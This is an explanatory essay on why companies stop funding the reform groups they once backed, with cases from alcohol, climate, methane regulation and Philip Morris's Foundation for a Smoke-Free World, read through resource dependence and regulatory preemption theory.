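# Why industries stop funding the reform movements they once supported

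## What it means for an industry to fund reform, and to stop

Companies whose products do harm often pay people to reduce that harm. Alcohol producers have paid for safe-driving campaigns and medical research on alcohol, and a cigarette maker has funded work to move smokers to less dangerous nicotine products. Banks have joined climate alliances, social media companies have employed teams to remove abuse from their platforms, and AI companies pay for research on AI safety. Companies in several of these industries later ended their support, some after a few years and others after decades.

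Companies may fund reform that can shrink the market for their products because the harm those products do brings taxes, lawsuits and advertising bans, and can trouble their own staff. A company with a safer product to sell may even profit from reform. Any of these reasons can lapse, and the company may then stop paying.

A patron is a company or group of companies that supports reform work. A reform group is the organisation, alliance or in-house team that does the work, whether or not critics think its purpose is sincere. Withdrawal means that the patron ends its support or cuts it sharply.

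### What a patron supplies, and how it leaves

Money is often the easiest form of support to replace. An advertising code covers only the companies that sign it, so an alliance that loses its large members loses part of its reach as well as their dues. Patrons also supply staff, especially when the reform group is a team inside the company, and access to data or products that outsiders cannot get elsewhere. This access can be valuable and hard to replace. For example, a charitable foundation could replace the grants that alcohol companies give Drinkaware, a British non-profit, but it could not put Drinkaware's web address on their products. Christiansen and Kroezen (2016), in *Institutional Maintenance Through Business Collective Action*, report that alcohol products in the UK have carried the address on their packaging since 2013, and that the site drew 8.3 million unique visitors in 2014.

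Patrons can withdraw in several ways, with different effects. A patron can end a grant outright, or taper it over several years so the group has time to find other money. It can leave an alliance, often just by sending a letter. If it closes an in-house team, the work stops and the people who knew how to do it scatter. Some patrons pay a final lump sum, which leaves the group with capital but no further claim on them. Others go bankrupt. Because they didn't decide to stop the work, their exit isn't evidence of whether they ever believed in it.

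### Dependence, and who has power over whom

Resource dependence theory, which Pfeffer and Salancik set out in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), is the usual tool for analysing such relationships. They start from the premise that no organisation produces everything it needs, so whoever controls what it needs has power over it. They took the core of the argument from the sociologist Richard Emerson. In his account, B's power over A equals A's dependence on B, which rises with how much A wants what B controls and falls with how easily A can get it elsewhere.

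This is a more exact idea than revenue dependence, the share of a group's income that comes from one source. Suppose two groups each get 60% of their income from one company, but only the first has a foundation ready to replace that money. Their revenue dependence is equal, yet only the second is in serious trouble if the company leaves. Nienhüser (2008) explains in *Resource Dependence Theory* that a resource may also be a very small part of what an organisation uses and still be critical, if the organisation cannot function without it. Access to a company's data could easily be such a resource.

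Dependence can also be mutual. Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, use the example of General Motors, which had no other large supplier of car bodies, and Fisher Body, which had no other customer of that size. A company may likewise need a reform group for credibility, or because a government expects the industry to have one. While that need lasts, the group has some power over the company. If the need fades, or another group can meet it, that power weakens even if the group's work hasn't changed.

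Davis and Cobb summarise the theory as advice to managers to deal with dependence through the least constraining arrangement that will work. They rank mergers as the most binding arrangement and, among those that involve other organisations, joining an association as the least. Reform work mostly falls towards the less binding end of that range, so a company that follows the advice will have chosen a form of support that it can leave.

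Nienhüser judges the theory empirically well confirmed. Davis and Cobb are more guarded, because the early tests compared whole industries, and a pattern across industries need not hold for the firms inside them. Most of that evidence also concerns mergers and seats on company boards, not charities losing donors. Nienhüser adds that Pfeffer and Salancik list the ways an organisation can respond to pressure but do not derive when it will comply or resist. The theory is therefore useful for identifying which groups a withdrawal would hurt, but much weaker for predicting when the withdrawal will come.

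### Walker's survey of American interest groups

Evidence on patrons themselves comes from political science. Groups pursuing a broad public benefit multiplied in the United States in the 1960s and 1970s, although the economist Mancur Olson had argued in 1965 that such groups should struggle to form, since people can enjoy the benefit without paying for it. Walker (1983), in *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America*, tried to find out how these groups were funded. In 1980 and 1981 he sent questionnaires to 913 national membership associations with an interest in public policy, excluding trade unions and individual companies, and received 564 usable replies.

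He sorted the groups by membership. Some drew members from an occupation in the profit-making sector, some from an occupation in the nonprofit and public sector, and some from both. "Citizen groups" were open to anyone.

| Kind of group | Had outside money at the start | 1980 income from members | 1980 income from outside gifts and grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit sector | 34% | 89% | 3% |
| Mixed | 56% | 74% | 19% |
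| Nonprofit sector | 60% | 63% | 24% |
| Citizen | 89% | 47% | 43% |

Income from members here means dues, publications and conference fees. Groups also tended to stay with the kind of patron that had launched them. The association between start-up money and later support from the same type of source was 0.37 for government agencies, 0.43 for foundations and 0.44 for individuals, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). These moderate associations suggest that many groups continued to depend on their first backers.

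Companies barely appear in the table, because Walker's outside sources were individuals, foundations, government agencies and other associations. He thought corporate patronage was substantial and mostly hidden inside dues. Dues can therefore make an association look self-supporting even when it depends on a few firms. In 1981, the US Chamber of Commerce had 215,000 members, who paid an average of about $265 each. Their dues ranged from $100 to more than $75,000 for a handful of major corporations.

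Walker's most vivid case of withdrawal is Students for a Democratic Society (SDS), the radical student movement of the 1960s. Its first sponsor, a small socialist organisation, threatened to cut it off in a dispute over supposed Communist infiltration. The movement grew anyway, from about 150 activists in 1962 to more than 20,000 dues-paying members in 1966, with grants from the United Auto Workers union as its principal income. As SDS became more radical, the union ended the grants, and the movement's staff and central office collapsed almost at once. Walker treats the lost money as the cause of the collapse, but the factions were already fighting before the union left, and the same radicalism that drove the union away was also splitting the members.

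Other researchers think Walker gave patrons too much credit. *Public Interest Group Entrepreneurship and Theories of Group Mobilization*, a survey of founders of such groups, rejects any strong version of his argument and attributes most of the groups to independent founders who acted without a patron's prompting. *Toward an Explanation of Public Interest Group Formation and Proliferation* (1996), which draws on 60 founders, lists patrons as one cause of the growth in numbers, alongside lower start-up costs, rising affluence and education, and rapid social change. The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because a founder who has the idea alone can still need a patron's money to carry it out, and the patron can withdraw that money.

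### How alcohol producers built their own reform bodies

Sometimes an industry sets up the reform organisations it funds. Christiansen and Kroezen studied "issue-based industry collectives", their term for non-profit organisations that several companies create and fund to deal with one social issue, in this case the harm alcohol does. They compiled a database of 48 such collectives, interviewed 18 industry insiders who had worked with them, and read 131 documents.

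The bodies began to appear in the 1970s and multiplied around 1990, as the World Health Organization pressed governments to treat alcohol as a public health problem, with higher taxes, restricted sales and advertising bans. Beer, wine and spirits producers had traditionally kept apart, but producers from more than one of these trades supported 32 of the 48 bodies. One company's reckless advertising could lead to regulation of them all. A separate body, at arm's length and with doctors on its board, also has more standing to speak about health than a trade association, which has little because it openly defends its members' interests.

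Nearly all of the bodies (44) did public education or advocacy, 24 ran codes of conduct, and 23 funded research. Together they promoted "responsible drinking", the idea that the problem lies with a minority of excessive drinkers and that individuals should control their own drinking. The World Health Organization instead sought to reduce drinking across the whole population. Christiansen and Kroezen conclude that the industry's bodies acknowledged the harm from alcohol while protecting its place in social life.

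Several of these bodies were decades old when the two researchers wrote. STIVA, founded in the Netherlands in 1982, still checked alcohol advertising. The Portman Group, founded in Britain in 1989, still supervised alcohol marketing there. Drinkaware had grown out of it as a separate organisation in 2006, under government pressure for more independence from the industry.

Brewers had funded the Foundation for Alcohol Research, an American body, since 1982. MillerCoors, Anheuser-Busch and Beer Canada all stopped by the end of 2015, citing "a shift in priorities", according to inside.beer's trade-press report *Belgium/USA*. The foundation stayed open, and Grantexec's *Alcoholic Beverage Medical Research Foundation*, a profile based on its tax filings, lists about $3 million in assets and four conference grants totalling $100,000 in 2024. The foundation's own web page, *Our Mission*, describes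 the research grants that were once its main purpose largely in the past tense.

The brewers also stayed involved in the issue of alcohol harm. AB InBev, the parent of Anheuser-Busch, has its own case study in Beer, Wine and Spirits Producers' *2015 Progress Report* on the industry's commitments to reduce harmful drinking. The companies plainly withdrew their support from the foundation, but they may have just turned to other organizations for the same kind of work.

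### Whether "abandon" is the right word

Saying that an industry abandoned a reform movement implies that it once meant to help. Companies generally describe their support as sincere, and some observers agree and think it became too expensive. Critics answer that the support was public relations from the start, so there was nothing to abandon. Others think that losing a patron can set a movement free. *Nonprofit Quarterly* (2006) described the underlying worry, which is that a nonprofit may exist to serve one party but have to satisfy the conditions of another that pays for it.

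A phrase like "a shift in priorities" fits all of these accounts, so other evidence is needed to tell them apart. If the support was sincere, the company's early papers should discuss how to reduce the harm, the company should have tolerated some findings it disliked, and its exit should follow a rise in cost or legal risk. If the support was public relations, the papers should focus on reputation and pending laws, and the exit should follow a drop in outside pressure, even where the cost stayed flat. Steering the group towards mild remedies is weaker evidence of public relations than critics tend to assume, because an executive may honestly believe in those remedies. Testing the claim about freedom requires comparing what the group said and achieved before and after the patron left, and comparing that record with those of similar groups that kept their patrons. The student movement offers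 little support for the claim, because it outgrew its first sponsor only by having a second.

Evidence about motive occasionally surfaces. In the 2010s five drinks companies agreed to pay about two thirds of the cost of a $100 million US National Institutes of Health trial of whether moderate drinking protects the heart. AB InBev was to pay $15.4 million in ten annual instalments, but it pulled out in June 2018, about three years in. In *A Letter from AB InBev to the Foundation for the National Institute of Health* (2018), the company said it had hoped for science-based insights, had "no role in the design or execution" of the research, and was leaving because recent questions could damage the study's credibility.

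*Alcohol Industry Involvement in the Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial* (Mitchell, Lesch and McCambridge, 2020) examines the e-mails that the health institutes had released, which cast doubt on that account. Companies had used a producer-funded body to discuss the trial's outcome measures, sample size and sites, and how to communicate any bad results. One executive suggested a narrower age range. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that the companies paid to advance their commercial interests. They also blame the researchers, who had approached the industry first, and the officials who helped to win its support. Outside reviewers found that the design could show benefits while missing harms.

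These e-mails are about the best evidence of motive available in this industry, but they show only what executives wrote to officials and scientists, not to each other. Mitchell and colleagues point out that few internal alcohol company documents are accessible, unlike those of tobacco companies. The motive for paying also does not explain the exit, since neither a cynical funder nor a sincere one had any use for a trial that nobody would believe. The exit did not end the trial. Williams reported in *Anheuser-Busch Won’t Fund Controversial NIH Alcohol Study* that the institutes had already suspended enrolment, and that they closed the trial for good within days.

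### Why the known cases cannot give a rate

A scandal of that size attracts reporters, congressional hearings and academic papers. When the brewers ended three decades of support for the research foundation, the change got a footnote in Christiansen and Kroezen's study. A patron that renews the same grant every year gets even less notice. Anyone who collects well-known cases of withdrawal will therefore find many collapses, and may conclude that collapse is typical.

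Walker faced the same difficulty in reverse, because his survey could reach only groups that still existed in 1980. He warned that without figures for the groups that had disbanded, he could not be sure how the population had changed. Calculating a rate of withdrawal would require a full list of reform groups from the day each began, with a record of who funded them and for how long. Christiansen and Kroezen's database, which notes when each body was founded and when any of them dissolved, is a step towards one. But even a list of dissolutions would miss the Foundation for Alcohol Research, which lost its funding from brewers and is still open. The well-documented cases in tobacco, climate, social media and AI can show how withdrawal happens and what triggers it, but not how often it happens.

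## The threat of regulation as a reason to pay

The alcohol industry's reform bodies multiplied while governments were under pressure to regulate drinking. This timing suggests a strategy economists call preemption, in which companies that fear a law pay for voluntary reform in the hope of making the law less likely or less strict. If that is why companies pay, they should stop once the payments can no longer affect the law.

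*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) turned this idea into a formal model of voluntary abatement, meaning cuts in pollution that no law requires. Other economists have cited the journal version, published in 2000, hundreds of times.

### The model's three stages

Several identical companies run factories that pollute. Consumers want the companies' product to be cheap but dislike the pollution.

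In the first stage, the companies decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily, which may be none. Their choice is binding, for example because they build it into their machinery.

In the second stage, consumers see the voluntary cut and decide whether to organize politically. Organizing has a fixed cost, because they have to learn how the pollution affects them, find others who care and agree on what to ask for. There is no law unless they organize, in which case both sides lobby the government and their spending determines how much more abatement the law will require.

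In the third stage, the companies choose how much to produce and compete with each other to sell it. The more pollution they cut, whether voluntarily or because the law requires it, the higher their costs.

Economists solve such a model backwards. The companies work out what profit each level of abatement would leave them, then how hard each side would lobby, and only then choose the voluntary cut. Call that cut V and the fixed cost of organising f. Let A(V) be how well off consumers are if they accept V and stay at home, and F(V) how well off they are if they fight for more, after paying for lobbying but before paying f. Consumers stay at home if

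A(V) ≥ F(V) − f

The companies look for the smallest V that meets this condition. Let P(V) be their profit if they make that cut and nobody goes into politics, and W their profit if they cut nothing and fight. They make the cut only if

P(V) ≥ W

Both conditions can hold at once because a political fight uses up money on both sides. Some made-up numbers help here. Suppose a law would be worth 100 to consumers, who would have to spend 30 on lobbying and 20 on organising to get it. They would come out 50 ahead, so a voluntary cut worth 50 is enough to keep them at home. The companies get away with a smaller cut than the law would have required, and they also save their own lobbying money. (The full model is more complicated, because a voluntary cut also changes what each side would win in a fight.)

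### Two ways for the voluntary effort to end

Suppose organising costs 70 instead of 20. Consumers would gain nothing from a fight, so they don't organise whatever the companies do, and the companies have no reason to cut anything. Maxwell and colleagues call this a blockade. If organising is free, however, only a cut worth 70 will keep consumers from organising. So large a cut may cost the companies more than a fight would, in which case they cut nothing voluntarily and accept the risk of regulation.

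Preemption therefore works when organising is hard enough that the public will settle for less than it could win, but not so hard that companies can ignore the threat of regulation. Within that range, companies do more voluntarily as organising gets easier.

A company may end its voluntary effort either because regulation has become so unlikely that there is nothing to prevent, or because the public has become so well organised that preventing regulation costs too much. In the first case, the effort should shrink gradually to nothing as the threat fades. In the second, it should rise with the threat until preemption is no longer worthwhile, then drop from its highest level straight to zero. A company that quits in the middle of a strong campaign for a law could therefore be following the same logic as one that quits after the campaign has died.

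The second kind of ending isn't always possible. If lobbying is expensive enough, companies gain from preempting regulation even when organising is free, so they stop paying only when the threat fades. Maxwell and colleagues found that it is easy to construct numerical examples of either case.

Companies that act separately are worse at preempting regulation than companies that act together, because each would prefer its rivals to make the cuts. A company will still do its share if the public would otherwise push for regulation, so separate companies can sometimes preempt it, but under a narrower range of conditions. This gives companies a reason to work through a trade association or a joint body like those of the drinks producers. Maxwell and colleagues conclude that competition authorities should let companies coordinate on pollution cuts.

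That advice rests on the further result that preemption can leave both sides better off than a fight would, as long as one side's lobbying does not much alter the effectiveness of the other's. But a fight already falls short of what would be best for society. In the model, each of the many consumers is tempted to leave the lobbying to the others, so the resulting rules are too weak, and a voluntary cut can be even weaker than those rules.

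### From pollution cuts to grants

The model does not include grants to reform groups or subscriptions to alliances, so applying it to them is a somewhat uncertain inference. Cleaner machinery helps the public directly, while a grant helps only if the group does something useful with it. The bigger difficulty is that, as Maxwell and colleagues point out, voluntary pollution cuts have no strategic effect unless they are binding, and a company can easily end an annual grant. A public that understood this would doubt that the company would keep paying once the campaign for a law had dispersed. The companies in the model also never withdraw, so the predictions about withdrawal come from comparing situations in which organising costs more or less.

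The basic arithmetic still applies. If a hypothetical rule would cost a company $1 billion, a $10 million grant would pay for itself only if it lowered the chance of the rule by more than one percentage point.

| Chance of the rule without the grant | Chance with the grant | Value of the reduction | Worth $10 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 28% | $20 million | Yes |
| 3% | 2.8% | $2 million | No |
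| 95% | 94.5% | $5 million | No |

The grant removes one fifteenth of the risk in each of the first two rows. It costs more than it saves in the second row only because the risk is already so small. In the last row the rule is coming anyway, so the company would do better to keep its $10 million for compliance.

However, a company can still influence what a near-certain rule says. If the rule is 95% certain and the grant would make it 2% cheaper to comply with, the grant is worth $19 million. The company might then switch from trying to prevent the rule to trying to shape it, and keep paying a reform group that officials listen to. When a rule is very unlikely, the money has no such second use, so withdrawal seems a safer prediction than when regulation is close.

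### Toxic chemicals in the American states

Maxwell and colleagues tested one part of their theory, that companies do more when the threat of regulation is greater. From 1987 a federal law required American manufacturers to report their releases of several hundred toxic chemicals, and the public first saw the figures in June 1989. The study covers 17 of these chemicals, which were not then regulated. Their total releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992.

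For each state and year, Maxwell and colleagues divided the releases by the value of goods shipped by the seven industries mainly responsible. They measured political threat by membership in two conservation groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council. Membership averaged 2.2 people per thousand residents and ranged from 0.3 to 8.2. Pollution might itself affect membership, for instance if people who care about the environment move to cleaner states, so they used the membership predicted from a state's education, voting and other characteristics.

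States with more predicted members had cleaner industry, with releases per dollar lower by about 5% of the average for each additional member per thousand residents. The result is statistically significant but modest. Releases per dollar also fell by about 9% of the average each year regardless of membership, so membership can't explain most of the improvement.

A growing threat of regulation nationwide may be one reason companies cut their releases of 17 chemicals in the early 1990s. In February 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to cut these chemicals by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995, with no penalty for refusing. Releases of them fell by 42% from 1991 to 1994, compared with 22% for the other reported chemicals. Companies may have taken the request as a warning of regulation.

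Embarrassment would produce much the same pattern. Maxwell and colleagues cite James Hamilton's finding that companies in the first figures lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the figures were published. Other researchers found that the companies whose shares fell furthest later cut their releases more than their peers did. Investors may have feared regulation, but they may also have feared lawsuits or learned that these factories were wasteful. The membership measure has a similar weakness, because a well-educated state may have newer factories as well as more conservationists.

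The test offers little evidence about withdrawal. Releases per dollar converged over the period in every state but Montana, where, if anything, they rose. Maxwell and colleagues suggest that the public was still blockaded in Montana, which a single copper company had dominated for decades. They also raise the possibility that the new data made organising so easy in a state like California that companies gave up on voluntary cuts, but the convergence gives no sign of that. The test therefore supports the middle of the theory, with Montana as the only evidence for the first kind of ending and no example of the second.

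### Whether voluntary action weakens demand for rules

Preemption also requires that people who want regulation push less for it when companies act voluntarily. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2019) tested this in experiments with voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes by companies made all three groups less inclined to seek tougher government rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

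The result for activists and officials is more surprising, because they might be expected to see through the tactic. It also suggests that preemption is cheap, which would give companies a good reason to try it. But what people tell a researcher about a proposed rule is only indirect evidence of what a legislature will do, and the experiments help explain why a company would start paying much more than when it would stop. Because full participation is important, however, one large company's withdrawal may cost the voluntary programme much of its political value for the companies that remain.

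### Corporate foundations and members of Congress

Records of giving can show whether companies stop donating when their donations are no longer politically useful. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) covers donations from 1998 to 2014 by 324 foundations attached to large American companies. The average foundation gave nearly $6 million a year to about 125 recipients.

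Bertrand and colleagues followed members of the House of Representatives as they moved between committees. A member who joins a committee that deals with a company's lobbying issues becomes more useful to that company. If the company's foundation then gives more to charities in the member's district, politics is a likely reason. They compared each foundation's giving to a district with its giving to the same district at other times, so a bank's constant preference for New York charities could not explain an increase.

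In one example from their paper, the Walmart Foundation gave $6,000 in 2010 to the Joe Baca Foundation, a charity in Representative Joe Baca's California district. Baca sat on the Financial Services Committee, and Walmart was then fighting Visa and Mastercard over card fees.

Foundation giving did follow committee seats. It also fell by roughly 5% in a member's district during the member's last two-year term, then recovered over the following terms as the successor gained seniority. Contributions to candidates from companies' political action committees (PACs) followed the same cycle, falling by more than a quarter. This is the most direct evidence available that companies withdraw some of their charitable giving when it stops being politically useful. Bertrand and colleagues think the foundations moved the money to other districts, so a charity could lose its grant even though the foundation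 was giving away as much as before.

The estimate of how much charitable giving is political comes from comparing it with PAC contributions. When the number of relevant issues that a member handled rose by 1%, PAC contributions rose by 0.637% and charitable giving by only 0.040%. If PAC money is entirely political and politically motivated charity responds just as strongly, the political share of charity is 0.040 divided by 0.637, or 6.3%. The statistical margin runs from 2.7% to 10.4%, and a less strict version of the analysis gives 15.9%. The result also depends on the assumption of equal response. If a committee seat raises the value of PAC money by twice as much as it raises the value of charity, the share doubles to 12.6%.

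Corporate giving that follows congressional committee seats came to about $1.13 billion of the $18 billion that American companies gave in 2014, around two and a half times what PACs gave candidates in a year. But it was only about 6% of the total, which is evidence against the view that preemption explains corporate giving in general. If the rest does not follow committee seats, companies must have other reasons for most of their giving, and most of it should survive a change in Congress.

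The political share of giving to reform groups could be much higher than 6.3%. That figure covers charity of every kind, including gifts to schools and religious organisations that have nothing to do with the harm a company causes. The method also counts giving as political only if it tracks committee assignments. A grant intended to calm public opinion or please a regulator would count as non-political, although it is the kind of giving the preemption theory describes.

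Bertrand and colleagues looked at environmental charities separately and found no significant response to committee seats. The response was largest for education. That makes sense if members of Congress want credit for gifts that local voters will notice, but a company hoping to head off an environmental law has no particular need to give in any one member's district. Preemption may therefore matter more for reform groups than the 6.3% figure implies, but nobody has measured how much more.

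### The American climate bill of 2009

A real legislative threat rose and collapsed in the United States within about a year, while three voluntary climate bodies were operating.

The Chicago Climate Exchange had opened for trading in 2003 with 13 members and eventually had about 400. Members made legally binding promises to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to 6% below their 1998–2001 average by 2010, and could trade permits with each other to do it. Outside auditors checked the results. Climate Leaders, an EPA programme, helped companies set goals and gave them favourable publicity, but did not require independent checks. The US Climate Action Partnership was an alliance of large companies and environmental groups, formed in 2007 to call for a federal limit on emissions.

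On 26 June 2009, the House of Representatives passed the Waxman-Markey bill by 219 votes to 212. The bill would have capped emissions and made companies hold tradable permits for them. No such bill had passed either chamber before. On Intrade, a website where people bet on political events, only this vote ever pushed the estimated chance of a cap-and-trade law above 50%.

Ilić and Mollet (2021), in *Voluntary corporate climate initiatives and regulatory threat*, used the vote to estimate how much investors valued membership. They studied 31 listed members of the exchange and 41 members of Climate Leaders, excluding companies that had other important news at the time. They used the previous 100 trading days to estimate how each share normally moved with the market, then measured how far it departed from that pattern after the vote, a difference called the "abnormal return".

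Over the Monday and Tuesday, members of the exchange gained 0.82% more than expected, after allowing for their industries' performance. There was no measurable effect for Climate Leaders. Because investors had partly expected the bill to pass, Ilić and Mollet regard 0.82% as a minimum for what membership was worth under a carbon law.

I would not lean on it heavily.

The figure is weak evidence, though, because a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in eleven or twelve even if membership were worthless, and the gap disappears if the Friday before the vote is included.

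The gain also suggests a motive other than preventing a law, namely preparing for one. If investors had valued the exchange as a way of stopping a law, its members' shares should not have risen when the law became more likely. More likely, investors thought these companies could comply at lower cost, because they had practised cutting and trading emissions or had been good at it before they joined. Such preparation is worth most when a rule is certain, so a company that pays for it has no reason to leave at that point, but should leave if the rule becomes unlikely.

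Support for the bill weakened in the months after the vote, and in February 2010 BP, ConocoPhillips and Caterpillar left the US Climate Action Partnership. Senator Lindsey Graham, who had joined the Senate's effort in November 2009, dropped out on 23 April 2010, and the Senate Democrats abandoned the bill on 22 July. The EPA announced on 15 September that it would end Climate Leaders. In November the Chicago Climate Exchange announced that it would shut its trading programme, because companies had lost interest in trading emissions without a law.

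The end of the exchange is what the theory predicts when the threat of regulation fades. Members had also promised cuts only through 2010, so the exchange would have needed new promises just after the law failed. That may be why the programme ended all at once instead of losing members gradually.

Other parts of the sequence fit less well. Permits on the exchange sold for about $3 a tonne on average from 2005 to 2008, but for about $1 in 2009, the year the House passed the bill. If the threat of a law gave the permits their value, the price should have risen. The recession may have lowered it by reducing emissions, and traders may have doubted that a federal scheme would honour voluntary permits.

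BP, ConocoPhillips and Caterpillar left the partnership five months before the Senate gave up on the bill. The timing alone is not a serious problem for the idea that companies fund reform to head off regulation, since the bill's chances were already shrinking. A bigger problem is that the partnership was campaigning for a law, so its members were not obviously trying to prevent one. They may have wanted to influence its terms. ConocoPhillips complained that the House bill and the Senate proposals put transport fuels and American refineries at a disadvantage and neglected natural gas, which suggests it had lost an argument about the bill's contents.

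The government ended Climate Leaders, so its closure is not a case of corporate withdrawal, but many companies had already left. Membership lists that Ilić and Mollet collected show 264 companies in May 2009 and 191 in August 2010. The number that had not yet set a goal fell from 158 to 72, while the number that had set or met one rose from 106 to 119. The companies that left were mostly those that had committed to the least. Because the lists date from before the bill's rise and after its collapse, they don't show whether companies left because a law looked likely or because it no longer did.

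### When a company wants the rule

A rule that costs a company money can still help the company if it costs competitors more. A large producer may be able to afford to comply and take customers from smaller rivals that cannot. Such a company would pay for reform to get the rule, and might stop paying if the terms became unfavorable to it.

In *Breaking ranks*, Drahos (2025) examined this and other motives in the fight over American rules on methane, a greenhouse gas that leaks from oil and gas equipment. He carried out 71 confidential interviews, including 28 with people from oil and gas companies and their trade associations, and read internal documents that a congressional inquiry had released.

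Under President Obama, the oil and gas industry was united against federal methane rules. A few companies privately favoured the rules but said nothing in public, partly to keep their influence with the rest of the industry. After President Trump set out to repeal the rules, 12 companies publicly supported federal regulation, starting with ExxonMobil, BP, Shell and Equinor. Under President Biden, the American Petroleum Institute, a leading trade association, also supported it.

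The 12 companies can't have been trying to preempt regulation, because they spoke up for it while the government was removing it. Drahos finds several reasons for their change of position. Equipment for detecting and stopping leaks had become cheaper, and some companies had already reduced their emissions under pressure from investors. Some also preferred one federal rule to many different state rules. He thinks the chance to impose costs on competitors may also have played a part. One executive described a serious rift between the large international companies that wanted the rules and the independent producers that opposed them. One would expect that split if the large companies hoped to burden smaller ones, but also if they simply found the rules easier to afford.

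Supporting a rule in public costs much less than funding a reform group for years, so the methane case can't show how long such a patron would keep paying. It does make departures harder to interpret. A company that leaves a reform group just as a law approaches may have given up on stopping the law, or it may have wanted a law but disliked the one on offer. Leaving may not mean that it has turned against regulation. BP and ConocoPhillips left the climate partnership in 2010, but both were among the 12 companies that later defended the methane rules.

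## Tobacco harm reduction: how Philip Morris ended its funding

A cigarette company can support efforts to end smoking and still make money if it sells smokers another product. Philip Morris International makes Marlboro and other cigarettes for markets outside the United States, while a separate company sells them inside the country. It also makes IQOS, a device that heats tobacco without burning it, and in November 2022 it bought Swedish Match, the maker of ZYN nicotine pouches. Smoke-free products brought in $3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2023, or 36.2% of the company's revenue (Philip Morris International, 2023).

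Tobacco harm reduction is the idea that smokers who cannot or will not quit should switch to products that deliver nicotine without smoke, because burning tobacco does most of the damage. STAT (2024) compares it with giving clean needles to people addicted to opioids. The idea has split the anti-smoking movement. Supporters can point to Sweden and Japan, where smoke-free products are popular and cigarette sales have fallen sharply (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *How a Debate Over Vaping Might Derail the War on Tobacco*, 2023). Opponents fear that the new products will addict people who would never have smoked, and suspect that tobacco companies talk about harm reduction mainly to sell these products.

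### What recognition is worth

Smokers and doctors have good reason to distrust a cigarette company that says its new product is safer. They might believe a public health body that says the same, and so might a government deciding how heavily to tax the product or whether to ban it. Many doctors need persuading, since roughly 80% of those in a 2018 survey cited by STAT wrongly believed that nicotine directly contributes to cancer. A doctor who believes that is unlikely to recommend nicotine pouches.

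The value of a grant to a harm reduction group therefore depends partly on how much the group improves the company's chance of recognition. As a made-up example, if recognition would bring in $1 billion of profit and a foundation raises the chance of it from 10% to 20%, the foundation is worth $100 million to the company. If health bodies refuse to deal with the foundation, it might raise the chance only to 11%, which would make it worth $10 million. It would also be worth $10 million if the company could raise the chance to 60% by itself and the foundation added one more point. A company may lose interest because the group has failed or because the company's own efforts are going well.

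Philip Morris has had some success on its own. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a company to market a tobacco product as "modified risk". By October 2023, Philip Morris International had reported such authorisations for versions of IQOS and for one of Swedish Match's brands of snus, a tobacco that users place under the lip. In July 2026, Global Action to End Smoking's *Global Action Community Newsletters* reported that the FDA had authorised 20 ZYN products to carry the claim that switching to them from cigarettes lowers the risk of several diseases.

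But an American authorisation doesn't bind other countries, and many of them look to the World Health Organization (WHO) for advice on tobacco. Philip Morris International evidently still cares what the WHO says. In its *2024 Philip Morris Annual Report* (2025), the company complains that the WHO and many tobacco control advocates "continue to confuse the discourse" about smoke-free products.

### The pledge, the refusals and the cuts

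In September 2017 Philip Morris pledged about $80 million a year for 12 years to a new charity, the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. The foundation would pay for research on ending smoking and help tobacco farmers prepare for lower demand. Its first president was Derek Yach, a former WHO executive. Philip Morris was the foundation's only contributor (Meyer 2017, *Philip Morris Pledges Almost $1 Billion to Anti-Smoking Fight*).

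Philip Morris could easily afford the $960 million it pledged. Tobacco Tactics' *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World*, a history by tobacco control researchers at the University of Bath, puts the annual payment at 1% of the company's profits and about half of what it reportedly spent on sponsoring Ferrari's Formula One team.

In its launch statement, in Tobacco Reporter's *Foundation commits to end smoking* (2017), the foundation said that it expected money from sources other than Philip Morris and that its rules kept tobacco companies out of its governance. A film director whose company worked on the launch said that the Gates Foundation and Bloomberg's charity would contribute, but both promptly denied it.

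The WHO announced in 2017 that it would not work with the foundation, and urged governments and the public health community to refuse too. It saw a clear conflict of interest in a tobacco company funding a health foundation, particularly one that might promote the company's own products. The deans of leading public health schools, including those at Harvard and Johns Hopkins, said they would not take its money. When Yach wrote to the WHO's executive board in January 2019 to propose working together, 279 health organisations and public health leaders signed a letter urging the WHO to reject any affiliation.

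Some recipients backed out as well. BRAC, a Bangladeshi development charity, said in 2019 that it would return its grant, and the University of Cape Town declined further money after protests from staff in its health faculty. That October, a scientific journal withdrew a special issue that the foundation had been preparing, after the managing editors learned of the foundation's ties to the tobacco industry.

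In September 2020, Philip Morris cut its funding commitment for 2020 to 2029 from $800 million to $370 million. It would pay $45 million a year in 2020 and 2021, then $35 million a year through 2029. The foundation lost 14 people, about 38% of its staff, that month, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World People*. The new agreement also narrowed the promise that the foundation would be free from influence to cover only "improper influence".

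The payments soon fell below the new schedule. The foundation received $40 million in 2021, the year Yach left. In 2022 it could draw up to $35 million, but it received only the annual minimum of $17.5 million. That was 78% less than Philip Morris had paid in 2019, and the company had not yet announced that it was leaving.

### Why reports of the final payment differ

On 12 October 2023, the foundation announced the end of the pledge and the appointment of a new president, Clifford Douglas. Douglas was a surprising choice because he had fought cigarette companies since the 1980s. He was a key source for a television investigation of how they manipulated nicotine, and Philip Morris had sued the broadcaster for $10 billion over it. STAT reports that he negotiated the split before taking the job, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy says he joined only after the board had agreed to break completely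 with Philip Morris.

Philip Morris gave the foundation $140 million in 2023. According to Tobacco Tactics, which cites the termination agreement, this consisted of a regular payment of $17.5 million in July and a later final grant of $122.5 million. Some reports therefore put the final payment at $122.5 million and others at $140 million. The foundation's tax return lists the full $140 million as a contribution, and Philip Morris recorded the same amount as the cost of ending the agreement.

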